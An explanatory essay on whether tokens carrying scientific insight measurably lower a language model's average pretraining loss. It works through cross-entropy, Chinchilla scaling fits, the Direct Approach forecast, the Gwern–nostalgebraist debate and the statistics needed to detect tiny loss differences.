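# Whether Research-Relevant Tokens Measurably Affect a Language Model's Average Pretraining Loss

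## What average loss measures and which tokens count as research-relevant

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To pretrain one, developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each position. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average loss, a measure of prediction error averaged over all of these predictions. A recent model may train on more than ten trillion tokens, and hardly any of them carry a scientific insight. Most are words like "the", punctuation, or parts of names or stock phrases. It is not obvious whether the few tokens that carry an insight measurably affect the average loss. This matters because people have used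 average loss to forecast when AI will be able to do research.

### Cross-entropy loss

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A token predicted with certainty has a loss of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Cross-entropy loss is the mean of these per-token losses, and researchers usually measure it on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. "Average loss" below means this quantity.

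Take a sentence from an imaginary astronomy paper, "The absorption lines show that the gas is helium", and suppose a model gave its last four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| gas | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| helium | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The losses add up to 5.52, so the average is 1.38 nats. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Here it is about 4, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

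Suppose a better model doubles the probability of "helium", from 0.05 to 0.10. The loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats. The average falls by 0.17 nats, which is the token's contribution, its share of all tokens (one in four) times the improvement on it. A model that instead doubled the probability of "gas", from 0.20 to 0.40, would lower the average by the same amount. You couldn't tell from the two averages alone which model had learned some astrophysics and which had learned only that astronomers often write about gas.

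### Reducible and irreducible loss

No model could bring the average down to zero, because a lot of text isn't fully determined by what precedes it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that the loss of any model equals the entropy of the text plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, and the KL divergence is the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

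Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called these two parts irreducible and reducible loss. They trained models of many sizes on images, video and mathematics problems, and found that loss followed a constant plus a term that shrank smoothly with scale. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the KL divergence. This interpretation assumes, as they stated, that an infinitely large transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) with unlimited data would match the data exactly. They could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the constant for language.

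Regularities of this kind go by the name of scaling laws, and the best-known one for language came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^a is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. As N and D grow, both penalties shrink towards zero and L approaches E. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, with exponents a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model the team trained using its predictions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it with the same interpretation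 of E.

The 1.69 figure is an extrapolation, the level at which the fitted curve flattens if it is extended to infinity. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) converts it to about 0.54 bits per character and compares it with estimates from text compression and from guessing games with human subjects, most of which are nearer 0.8. Part of the gap may come from how well the tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, fits the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted. Any estimate of how much reducible loss a model has left is therefore fairly uncertain, and becomes more so as the model nears the supposed floor.

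The floor also depends on the text the model has already seen. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, conditioning on more text never raises the entropy and often lowers it. For example, if the astronomy paper has already listed the wavelengths of the absorption lines, a good enough predictor could name the gas. Otherwise, the word "helium" carries some information from the telescope observation that no amount of reasoning would recover.

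### Research-relevant tokens

Call a token research-relevant if predicting it from the preceding text takes a step of scientific reasoning or a novel conclusion, and not just wording, format or recall. A competition problem shows the idea in miniature. The task is to find the largest positive integer n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100, and a solution might run:

> We evaluate n³ + 100 at n = −10, which gives −900. So n + 10 must divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900, so n = 890.

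| Part of the solution | What its prediction takes |
|---|---|
| "We", "which gives", "So", "The largest" | wording |
| "n³ + 100", "n + 10", the later mentions of "900" | notation and copying |
| "−900", "890" | routine arithmetic |
| "must divide" | recall of a standard theorem about remainders |
| "−10" | the decisive step |

The trick is to pick the value of n that makes n + 10 zero, which leaves only the remainder. The steps after that are routine. So about one or two of the roughly forty tokens are decisive, in a text that contains far more reasoning per token than an ordinary web page.

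The labels in that table depend on the surrounding text. If the worked steps are deleted, leaving only the problem and its answer, predicting "890" requires solving the whole problem rather than doing one subtraction. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) uses 890 as its example of such an answer token. Deriving it takes polynomial division, the Remainder Theorem and the properties of divisors, none of which fits easily into a single prediction. The paper adds that a model of limited capacity may be able to predict such tokens only by memorising them, which won't help it with the next problem.

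Whether a token is research-relevant depends on who or what is predicting it, and when. A model that has seen this problem often enough in training can recall the answer, so it can predict "890" without reasoning even when the steps are removed. Similarly, a number theorist would write "−10" by reflex, while a student might spend an hour on it. Any real discovery also takes less reasoning to predict over time, because textbooks and later papers repeat it until it can be recalled or looked up.

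It can also be hard to say which tokens contain the insight. In most tokenizers "−10" is at least two tokens, a sign and a number. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) describes the same thing in a model's written reasoning, where one step, such as setting a variable to zero, may take several tokens. Part of the idea behind "−10" is arguably already in the word "evaluate", because a reader who has got that far can partly guess what comes next. The problem is worse in research papers, because their titles and abstracts usually state the finding and the crucial words in the results section are then nearly copies. The number of research-relevant tokens therefore depends on whether one counts the initial statement of the finding, the argument for it or both.

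A token with high loss isn't necessarily research-relevant either, because surnames, typing errors and arbitrary choices of phrase are all hard to predict but aren't scientific content.

### The Direct Approach

Forecasting is the main reason to care about this bookkeeping. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to read a forecast off the loss curve. Both worked with Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and their method goes by the name of the Direct Approach. Its target is transformative AI, which Epoch takes to mean AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The reasoning goes like this:

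1. Reducible loss, read as KL divergence, is a measure of how easily a judge could tell the model's text from human text. An ideal judge who reads token by token gathers evidence at that rate. In Liu's shorthand, reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes about ln 10 (2.3) divided by the reducible loss per token. At 0.023 nats per token, that is 100 tokens.
2. Human judges are slower than the ideal one by some factor, which nobody has measured properly. A poll inside Epoch put the median guess at 53.
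3. If an expert judge cannot tell the model from a human expert over the full length of a task, the model must be at least as competent at that task. Barnett and Besiroglu's phrase is "indistinguishability implies competence".
4. The Chinchilla formula converts the required loss into an amount of computing power. Projections of spending, hardware and algorithms then convert computing power into a date.

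The third step uses scientific papers as the text to imitate. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post in which Barnett introduced the method, argues that a good paper is the end product of hypotheses, experiments and analysis, so a system that reliably produced such papers would have to be doing the science somehow. The length of a paper determines how long the imitation has to remain convincing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* used about 5,600 tokens as its anchor. With its default settings, it gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though Epoch warned against taking this as its authors' overall view.

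Liu used the same argument but reached a very different answer. Assuming a slowdown factor of 10 and no improvement in algorithms, Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT that could pass for a scientist over a whole paper would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. The two answers differ because their inputs differ, which suggests that we can conclude little from the loss curve alone.

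Barnett and Besiroglu claimed only an upper bound, because a system can be very good at something and still be easy to tell from a human, as a strong Go program can. Barnett also called the post's reading of cross-entropy loss "somewhat dubious" and wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

One reader of the post asked whether labs might keep lowering the average loss by adding text that has little to do with science, without any gain in scientific ability. Another complained that perplexity doesn't distinguish reciting what is known from working out something new. A third saw no reason why loss on random internet text should match loss on papers. Hoffmann and colleagues' own results show that loss differs by type of text. Measured in bits per byte, Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 on computer code, 0.50 on biomedical papers and 1.11 on a set of mathematics exercises.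 Their training mix consisted of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia, with no category for scientific papers. Barnett agreed that a law fitted to scientific text would be better but said that no such data were available.

A common worry is that an average may hide errors on the tokens that matter. An ideal judge leaves very little room for this. It reaches 10-to-1 odds after 2.3 nats of accumulated evidence, so a model can pass for a whole paper only if its total error stays below about 2.3 nats, and one badly botched step could reach that limit. If the judge is slower by Epoch's median factor of 53, the limit rises to about 122 nats per paper. A model could then be 5 nats worse than a perfect predictor on each of two dozen decisive tokens, match it everywhere else, and still pass.

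A real referee would probably do better than this judge, because referees read the key step closely and skim the rest, whereas the slowdown factor reduces the judge's attention evenly. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* also notes that one of the approximations fails if a model's output is nearly always human-like but occasionally contains a clear giveaway. The argument looks sound for imitation of papers at the limit, but much less secure at any realistic distance from it.

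*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a wide class of transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model copies some endlessly long string correctly and with full confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. The paper also tests Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a string of zeros and a second string that differs only in ending with a one. As the strings got longer, the average losses on the two converged, while the chance of copying the second string correctly collapsed. The Gemma curves were noisy, and copying bits is very different from research, but the critics of the Direct Approach had the same situation in mind, with one wrong token among thousands of right ones.

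### Contribution and indicator

That worry involves two questions. The first is whether the average loss falls noticeably when a model gets better at research-relevant tokens. The answer depends on those tokens' share of the total and on the size of the improvement, as with "helium" above. The claim that the most valuable abilities lie in the last part of the loss also concerns this question.

The other question is whether average loss is an indicator of research ability, meaning that the two move together for whatever reason. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading level because both increase with age. Average loss and research ability could be related in the same way, through model size and training data. A lower loss might then be a decent sign that a model is better at research, even if research-relevant tokens had no measurable effect on the average.

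Among children of the same age, shoe size is a poor indicator of reading ability. Average loss could likewise be a good indicator across models that differ mainly in scale, but a poor one when comparing two models with similar loss if one trained on far more science.

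## The claim that the deepest abilities lie in the last fraction of loss

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, popularized the idea that the last part of the loss matters most. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and Gwern wanted to explain why training a model only to predict text should make it good at so many other things.

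The explanation starts from the fact that people's writing is full of logic, causes and facts about the world, even when they aren't writing about any of those. A model can get a long way with simple statistics. Once it has used those up, the remaining errors are in places where you would have to understand something to guess what comes next. Gwern follows an imaginary model through training and gives its loss in bits per character. (At four characters to a token, 1 bit per character is about 2.8 nats per token.)

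| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation, plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words turn up together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to mean something | about 2 |
| Pronouns, genres, a few sentences at a time that sound human | 1 to 2 |
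| For comparison, a human guessing the next character | about 0.7 |

Gwern says these numbers are only illustrative and based them on small networks that predict text one character at a time. Their loss falls by about 3 bits almost immediately as they learn letter frequencies. Once the loss is near 2 bits, each further tenth of a bit takes more time and compute.

Gwern's example of a late, small gain is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned which names go with which gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its total loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so the average loss of a model that always gets the pronoun right is about 0.014 bits per character lower on this sentence, in line with Gwern's figure of "barely <0.02 bits per character". If such a choice came up only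 once every thousand characters, the average loss over the whole text would be only 0.001 bits per character lower.

The errors that remain after that are rarer still, such as a character who is alive and ten sentences later is dead, or an essay that drifts away from its own conclusion. Gwern estimates that fixing them would save less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per character, or about one bit every 1,700 words. That is below 0.0003 nats per token. Only reasoning can remove these errors, so Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". The essay compares this to human life, where nearly everyone handles nearly all everyday actions equally well, but one bad decision among millions can put a person in prison.

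### What a low loss guarantees

Like the Direct Approach, Gwern's argument is sound in the limit, because a model with no reducible loss can't lack any skill that helps to predict text. But the loss has to be very low before this applies. Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires a certain kind of reasoning, and that a model without it does 1 nat worse on those tokens. Lacking the skill then raises the average loss by only 0.00001 nats. A model with more reducible loss than that could lack the skill entirely, and the argument rules this out only once the model has learned practically everything else in the text, however trivial. The model may well learn the skill much earlier, but we can't use the argument to predict when.

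The human benchmark doesn't establish the date either. Gwern asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that got below 0.7 bits and predicted every string as well as a person does, but a model could meet the first condition without the second. It could beat people on average by knowing more surnames and stock phrases, and still do worse wherever the text calls for thought. According to *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting the next token, and people could hope to beat it only on a small set of tokens carefully selected for what we care about.

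Gwern's own comparison, in a footnote, instead puts GPT-3's error at around twice a human's. Gwern acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin, and part of it came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply a missing word. LAMBADA includes only passages where two people independently guessed the right word. This nearly amounts to selecting tokens that humans predict well, so the two claims may conflict less than they seem to.

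Gwern also had doubts about the argument, and compared it to a magic trick. Some algorithms would be intelligent in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Perhaps logical reasoning leaves so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. Perhaps the models of the day were far too small, or of the wrong design. Or a model might go on memorising facts indefinitely and never learn to reason. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern said that a model will memorise a great many facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss a lot, whereas reasoning only rarely helps predict the next token.

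GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because it could do things that GPT-2 couldn't. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and asked what another 30% reduction might bring if halving the loss had brought so much. The halving seems to come from mixing units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits, while the formula behind the 1.73 gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the drop is about a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, because a smaller fall in loss went with the same leap in ability. But this is one comparison between two models, and Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what the next drop would bring.

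### Nostalgebraist's reply

The most careful reply came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) in July of that year and published it, unfinished, in November. It breaks the enthusiasts' case into four premises:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the irreducible loss.
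3. A model that got there would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on étale cohomology (a branch of advanced geometry) as well as possible, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepts the first three premises and rejects the last. Somebody will pay for ten times the computing power if it brings a noticeable gain in intelligence. But if that gain takes a hundred successive tenfold increases, it will never be achieved, even if the other premises are all true.

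The post then describes an extreme case in which most of what people mean by general intelligence lies in the final sliver of loss just above the irreducible part. The difference in loss might be so small that it would be lost in sampling noise, the variation in measured loss that comes from which texts happen to be in the validation set. Detecting it would require a vastly larger validation set. To anyone watching the loss curve, training would look finished before most of this intelligence had begun to develop.

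nostalgebraist offered this as an illustration of how the fourth premise could fail, not as a prediction. The nearest thing to a mechanism is in nostalgebraist's notes for an unwritten section, which borrow an idea from a 2020 paper by Sharma and Kaplan. Text might vary widely in some directions and very little in others, like a pancake. A model would learn the wide directions first, and the abilities we care about might lie in the thin ones.

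The scenario makes it plausible that the ability contributes only a small reduction in loss. Whether it must also arrive late in training is a separate question. The "last" fraction of loss can mean either the smallest reductions or those that come at the end of training, and these can differ because a small reduction may come early.

There is fairly good reason to expect some deep abilities to appear early, because they're also useful for shallow text. Gwern's example is arithmetic. A model can memorise a few thousand sums but not all the sums on the internet, and at some point a general method for adding takes up less room than the list. The model learns to add from receipts and football scores, and can then use the skill on a physics paper. Adding correctly in physics papers might reduce the average loss by almost nothing, yet the model could do it long before the loss gets near its floor.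 But some steps in research probably have no everyday counterpart, and this argument doesn't apply to them.

Models also seem to acquire abilities in an order that has little to do with how deep those abilities are. In a later post, *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate skillfully between many pairs of languages.

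### Small savings that add up

A reader called janus replied to nostalgebraist with a different reason why small improvements might matter. Suppose that a task takes 100 tokens and that one bad token ruins it. These are the chances of getting to the end, with the corresponding loss if there is only one acceptable token at each step:

| Chance of an acceptable token | Chance of finishing the task | Loss per token (nats) |
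|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.105 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.001 |

Raising the probability a model gives each correct token from 99% to 99.9% lowers loss by only 0.009 nats per token, but because mistakes compound, it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This last reduction in loss is valuable even if no single token requires deep ability.

Nostalgebraist hadn't thought of this argument before, and asked why the quality of generated text improves so smoothly when writing an ordinary paragraph also takes many steps. Nostalgebraist suggested that part of the answer is that an odd word choice doesn't usually ruin a paragraph. The effect should be strong only for tasks where one mistake ruins the result, and only while a model's success rate per step is passing through a certain range. Writing a long proof may be one such task. The calculation also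 assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and fix them, which is less true of models that check their own work.

### Does a convex loss favour weaknesses?

Nostalgebraist's post also contains an argument against the sliver scenario. Cross-entropy loss is convex, so it falls much more when a low probability rises than when a high one rises by the same amount. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% saves 0.69 nats, while raising it from 50% to 51% saves 0.02. Nostalgebraist infers that a growing model improves first at what it does worst, becoming passable at everything long before it excels at anything. If so, larger models mostly make the same mistakes less often, and we should not expect a model to suddenly understand something.

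But if a model fixed its greatest weaknesses first, it would be passable at scientific reasoning quite early, rather than only in the last fraction of loss. Both ideas can be true only if the model imitates reasoning early and learns to reason later. Nostalgebraist seems to have believed something like this, and suggested in the comments that these models mostly store a compressed memory of their training text, including many examples of other people's abstract reasoning. Copying these examples is easier than learning to reason, and it could keep lowering the loss for a long time.

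The convexity argument also leaves out how often each skill comes up. Suppose a model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 1% to 99% on a reasoning step that occurs once in a million tokens. This lowers the average loss by 0.0000046 nats. Going from 50% to 51% on a word that makes up 1% of all text lowers it by 0.0002 nats, over forty times as much. So training may well favour the common word, depending on how much of the model's capacity each improvement takes up.

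A high loss on a kind of text, as on a single token such as a surname, needn't mean that the text is intellectually hard. Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, notes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that good models often have lower perplexity on difficult mathematics than on random web pages. A mathematics textbook is fairly predictable to a reader who understands the structure behind it, while a blog post may change the subject and mention friends no one has heard of. If a model's effort went wherever its loss was highest, much of it would go to predicting such blog posts.

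Whether weak areas actually catch up is something that one can measure. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) takes the ratio between the losses on two kinds of text and fits it with

G = γ F^Δβ

where F is the amount of computing power, γ is the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative the lagging text catches up, and if it is positive the gap widens. Nostalgebraist's argument would make it negative whenever a model starts out much worse at one kind of text. The formula itself leaves the sign open, as it should, since convexity alone doesn't settle it.

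Millidge's own account is closer to Gwern's. An earlier post, *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), treats training text as a long list of features ranked by how much each one reduces loss. It assumes that models learn the features in this order, with larger models or longer training getting further down the list. Millidge thinks that on ordinary web text, serious mathematics and AI research come far down the list, after forum styles and celebrity news. If so, getting better at predicting web text would still improve a model's mathematics, but extremely slowly.

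But a feature's position on the list depends on the training data. If developers train on a lot of mathematics, mathematical features move up the list and a much smaller model can learn them. Millidge believes this is why some tiny recent models are more capable than huge ones from a few years ago. So an ability in the last fraction of the loss on one mix of data could be fairly near the start on another.

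### How the predictions turned out

Nostalgebraist expected future language models to be useful but banal. They would automate the routine language tasks that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3, but they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not, and little would come of their abstract reasoning. That last prediction was clearly wrong, since later models have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

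The later post predicted that GPT-4 would not be very useful, and that for at least a year businesses would buy it for roughly the same uses as GPT-3. As a test, Nostalgebraist said that either this prediction or OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth would come true, but not both, and the revenue did grow as forecast.

Nostalgebraist wrote in the preface to the 2021 post that they no longer fully endorsed all of it. In a note added before publication, they also admitted overlooking BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests whose early results included two tasks where ability appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. By the time of the GPT-4 post, nostalgebraist accepted that some abilities appear abruptly.

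The post's complaint about how GPT-3 was tested has held up better. Much of the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than earlier models came from prompts containing a handful of solved examples. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. This could mean that scale had added very little, or that the prompts were bringing out only a small part of what GPT-3 could do. When GPT-3 failed to translate French to English without examples, janus found that it often hadn't attempted a translation. The examples helped by making clear which of the tasks it could already do was needed. Larger models may therefore score higher partly because they are better at guessing what the tester wants.

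*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a more recent post, takes the sceptical case further. Its example is a model that learns to predict moves from every recorded game of chess. The records come to several gigabytes, while Stockfish, a very strong chess program, fits into 3 or 4 megabytes. Most of what the model learns would be about how people play, including how they play badly, and only a little about how to win. The post predicts that useful abilities will level off while loss keeps falling, and that models will fail on novel, difficult problems. The example is good, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with the recent proofs.

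However, they don't prove Gwern right about loss. The models that produced them also had post-training, and developers had chosen their data with mathematics in mind. Nostalgebraist was too pessimistic about what language models would become, but that doesn't mean falling average loss is why they improved.

### Which loss would be low enough?

Nobody knows how low the average loss must go before a model can do innovative research in neuroscience, and it isn't clear how anyone could find out before a model got there. Gwern's argument implies that some loss would be low enough, but it doesn't include an estimate of that loss.

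Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that this is a general problem. The claim that loss falls along a power law is easy to test, because a curve that flattened out would refute it. But no result could count against the claim that new abilities emerge as loss falls, as long as nobody says which abilities will emerge or when. Naming an ability and a loss in advance would make the claim testable, as in "this model will be able to design a publishable neuroscience experiment once its loss reaches 1.8". If Millidge is right about the data, though, that loss threshold would apply only to models trained on a similar mix of text.

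## How large the contribution could be, and whether it could be detected

In the "helium" example, the contribution was the token's share times the improvement on it. The same arithmetic, applied to a whole validation set, gives a rough estimate of how much research-relevant tokens contribute.

### Token share times improvement

Take a validation set of T tokens and sort them into kinds, so that each token belongs to exactly one kind. If kind k has n_k tokens with a mean loss of L_k, the losses on that kind add up to n_k L_k. Summing over all kinds and dividing by T gives the average loss:

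L = Σ p_k L_k

where p_k = n_k / T is the token share of kind k. Now let a second model predict the same text. The shares stay as they were, so the average falls by

ΔL = Σ p_k d_k

where d_k is the mean improvement on kind k, which is negative if the second model does worse. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one kind of token. This is bookkeeping and holds for any two models, provided that both use the same tokenizer and nobody re-sorts the tokens between the two measurements.

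An improvement of 1 nat multiplies the probability the model gives the right token by 2.7, raising it, for example, from 5% to 14%. If the loss on research-relevant tokens falls by 1 nat and nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.01 nats when those tokens make up 1 in 100, by 0.0001 nats at 1 in 10,000, and by 0.000001 nats at 1 in 1,000,000.

The improvement could be more than 1 nat, but its practical ceiling is about 10 nats. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, which is the starting loss that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists for the Chinchilla experiments. The loss on a token could fall by much more than that only if the model had given the token almost no probability. So a bigger improvement might raise these contributions about tenfold, whereas the token share could change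 them by a factor of thousands.

### Comparison with ten times the compute

A natural yardstick is how much the loss falls when developers use ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing model size and data about equally, so a developer with ten times the compute would multiply each by √10 and train a model with 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens.

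In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for finite model size then falls from 0.085 to 0.058 nats, and the penalty for finite data falls from 0.142 to 0.102 nats. Together, these reduce the loss by 0.067 nats.

| Token share | Contribution of a 1-nat improvement | As a fraction of the gain from 10× compute | Extra compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | about 1/7 | 34% |
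| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 1/700 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | about 1/70,000 | 0.003% |

In the middle row, a model that became 2.7 times better at the decisive steps of science would have the same average loss as a model that learned no science but trained with 0.3% more compute.

The constants in the formula are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The calculation above uses unrounded values, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found in comments in the original paper's source files. The rounded values printed in the original paper give a gain of 0.072 nats. *Chinchilla Scaling* also reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The refitted constants give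 a gain of 0.053 nats.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to Chinchilla-style runs on C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages, and its constants also give about 0.05. The constants in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which come only from the Chinchilla runs that used less compute, give about 0.04.

Two sets of experiments on other text point to larger gains, though both estimates are long extrapolations. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) fitted a curve to models of up to 13 billion parameters, and extending it to Chinchilla's scale gives 0.13 nats. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters. Its constants give 0.11 to 0.18 nats, depending on whether the fit includes small models trained on enormous amounts of text.

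Whichever fit is right, a contribution of 0.0001 nats is only 1/1,800 to 1/400 of the reduction in loss from ten times the compute.

### How common research-relevant tokens are

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, in which a small language model labelled every document by subject and quality. Mathematics made up less than 0.5% of the archive. A stricter filter, for mathematics pages that contain reasoning and are technically correct, kept 29 billion tokens, or 0.12%. Other sciences would add to that, though a page about science is often a school exercise or a news story rather than research.

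Developers can raise the share of research-relevant tokens in the training mix as much as they like. To test the mathematics dataset, its builders trained a model on 320 billion tokens of general web text and then on 80 billion tokens from the dataset, a fifth of the total. But the share that counts for the average loss is the one in the validation set, which may differ from the share in the training mix.

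There seems to be no published estimate of the fraction of tokens in scientific text that are decisive, so the best available estimate is a range. The competition solution about n³ + 100 had one or two decisive tokens in about forty, and few texts are that dense. At the low end, a paper of about 5,000 tokens might have a single unexpected step, with everything else following from it by standard methods, which would make the fraction 1 in 5,000. With ten such steps, it would be 1 in 500.

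| Case | Scientific text | Decisive tokens within it | Token share | Contribution of a 1-nat improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.0000002 |
| Middle | 1% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.00002 |
| High | 10% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 400 | 0.0025 |

The percentages in the second column are also guesses, loosely based on the mathematics figures. The high case assumes that a tenth of the text is as dense as a competition solution. No ordinary web collection meets that assumption, but a developer who trained heavily on worked solutions might get close, and the contribution would then be equivalent to about 7% more compute. For ordinary pretraining text, a value near the middle case seems most likely, so the share of 1 in 10,000 used below is a little high.

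### Sampling error

Suppose that two finished models have scored the same validation set, and the question is whether the second really predicts this type of text better. For each token, subtract the second model's loss from the first's. The mean of these differences is the measured fall in average loss. If the differences have a standard deviation of s and are independent of each other, the standard error of their mean is s/√n for n tokens. For a true fall of δ to equal three standard errors, the validation set needs

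n = (3s/δ)²

tokens. Three standard errors is a fairly strict test, since two equally good models would produce a fall that large by luck only about once in 740 comparisons.

If s is 0.5 nats, an assumed value for two fairly similar models, detecting a fall of 0.0001 nats takes (1.5/0.0001)² tokens, or 225 million. That is a lot of text but feasible. A contribution of 0.01 nats would need only 22,500 tokens, while one of 0.000001 nats would need 2.25 trillion, more than Chinchilla's entire training set.

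The test needs fewer tokens because both models score the same text. If each model had its own validation set and per-token losses had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the variance of the difference would be 8 instead of 0.25, and the same test would need 32 times as many tokens.

The weakest assumption here is that tokens are independent, and published measurements contradict it. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, measured loss on 204,800 sequences containing 838 million tokens in total. For a model with 50 million parameters, they estimated a standard error of 0.00063 nats. If the tokens were independent, that standard error would imply a standard deviation of 18 nats in the loss on single tokens. This is far too large, because guessing uniformly at random from their vocabulary gives a loss of only about 11 nats per token.

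Tokens in the same sequence tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict. If the true standard deviation of per-token loss is about 3 nats, the 838 million tokens are equivalent to only about 23 million independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 37. With about 4,100 tokens in a sequence, an average correlation of just 0.009 between them is enough to cause this.

Subtracting one model's loss from another's on the same text removes whatever makes a document hard for both. But improvements probably cluster within documents too, since a model that has learned some chemistry will do better throughout a chemistry paper. If the factor of 37 also applied to the differences, the number of tokens needed would rise from 225 million to about 8 billion. A safer method is to average the differences within each document and treat each document as one observation.

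### Run-to-run variation

Sampling error is the only statistical problem when comparing two particular models. Usually, though, people want to know about a method, such as whether adding a collection of physics papers to the training data lowers the average loss. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the text in a random order, so two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses. A larger validation set makes the measurement of each loss more precise, but it doesn't remove the difference between them.

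The remedy is to train several models each way and compare the means. If the final loss has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and there are m independent runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/m). Three standard errors then equal δ when

m = 2(3σ/δ)²

With σ = 0.001 nats and δ = 0.0001 nats, this comes to 1,800 runs of each kind. At Chinchilla's scale, the experiment would take 3,600 times as much compute as training Chinchilla did.

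| Token share | Validation tokens needed (s = 0.5) | Runs of each kind needed (σ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22,500 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 225 million | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.25 trillion | 18 million |

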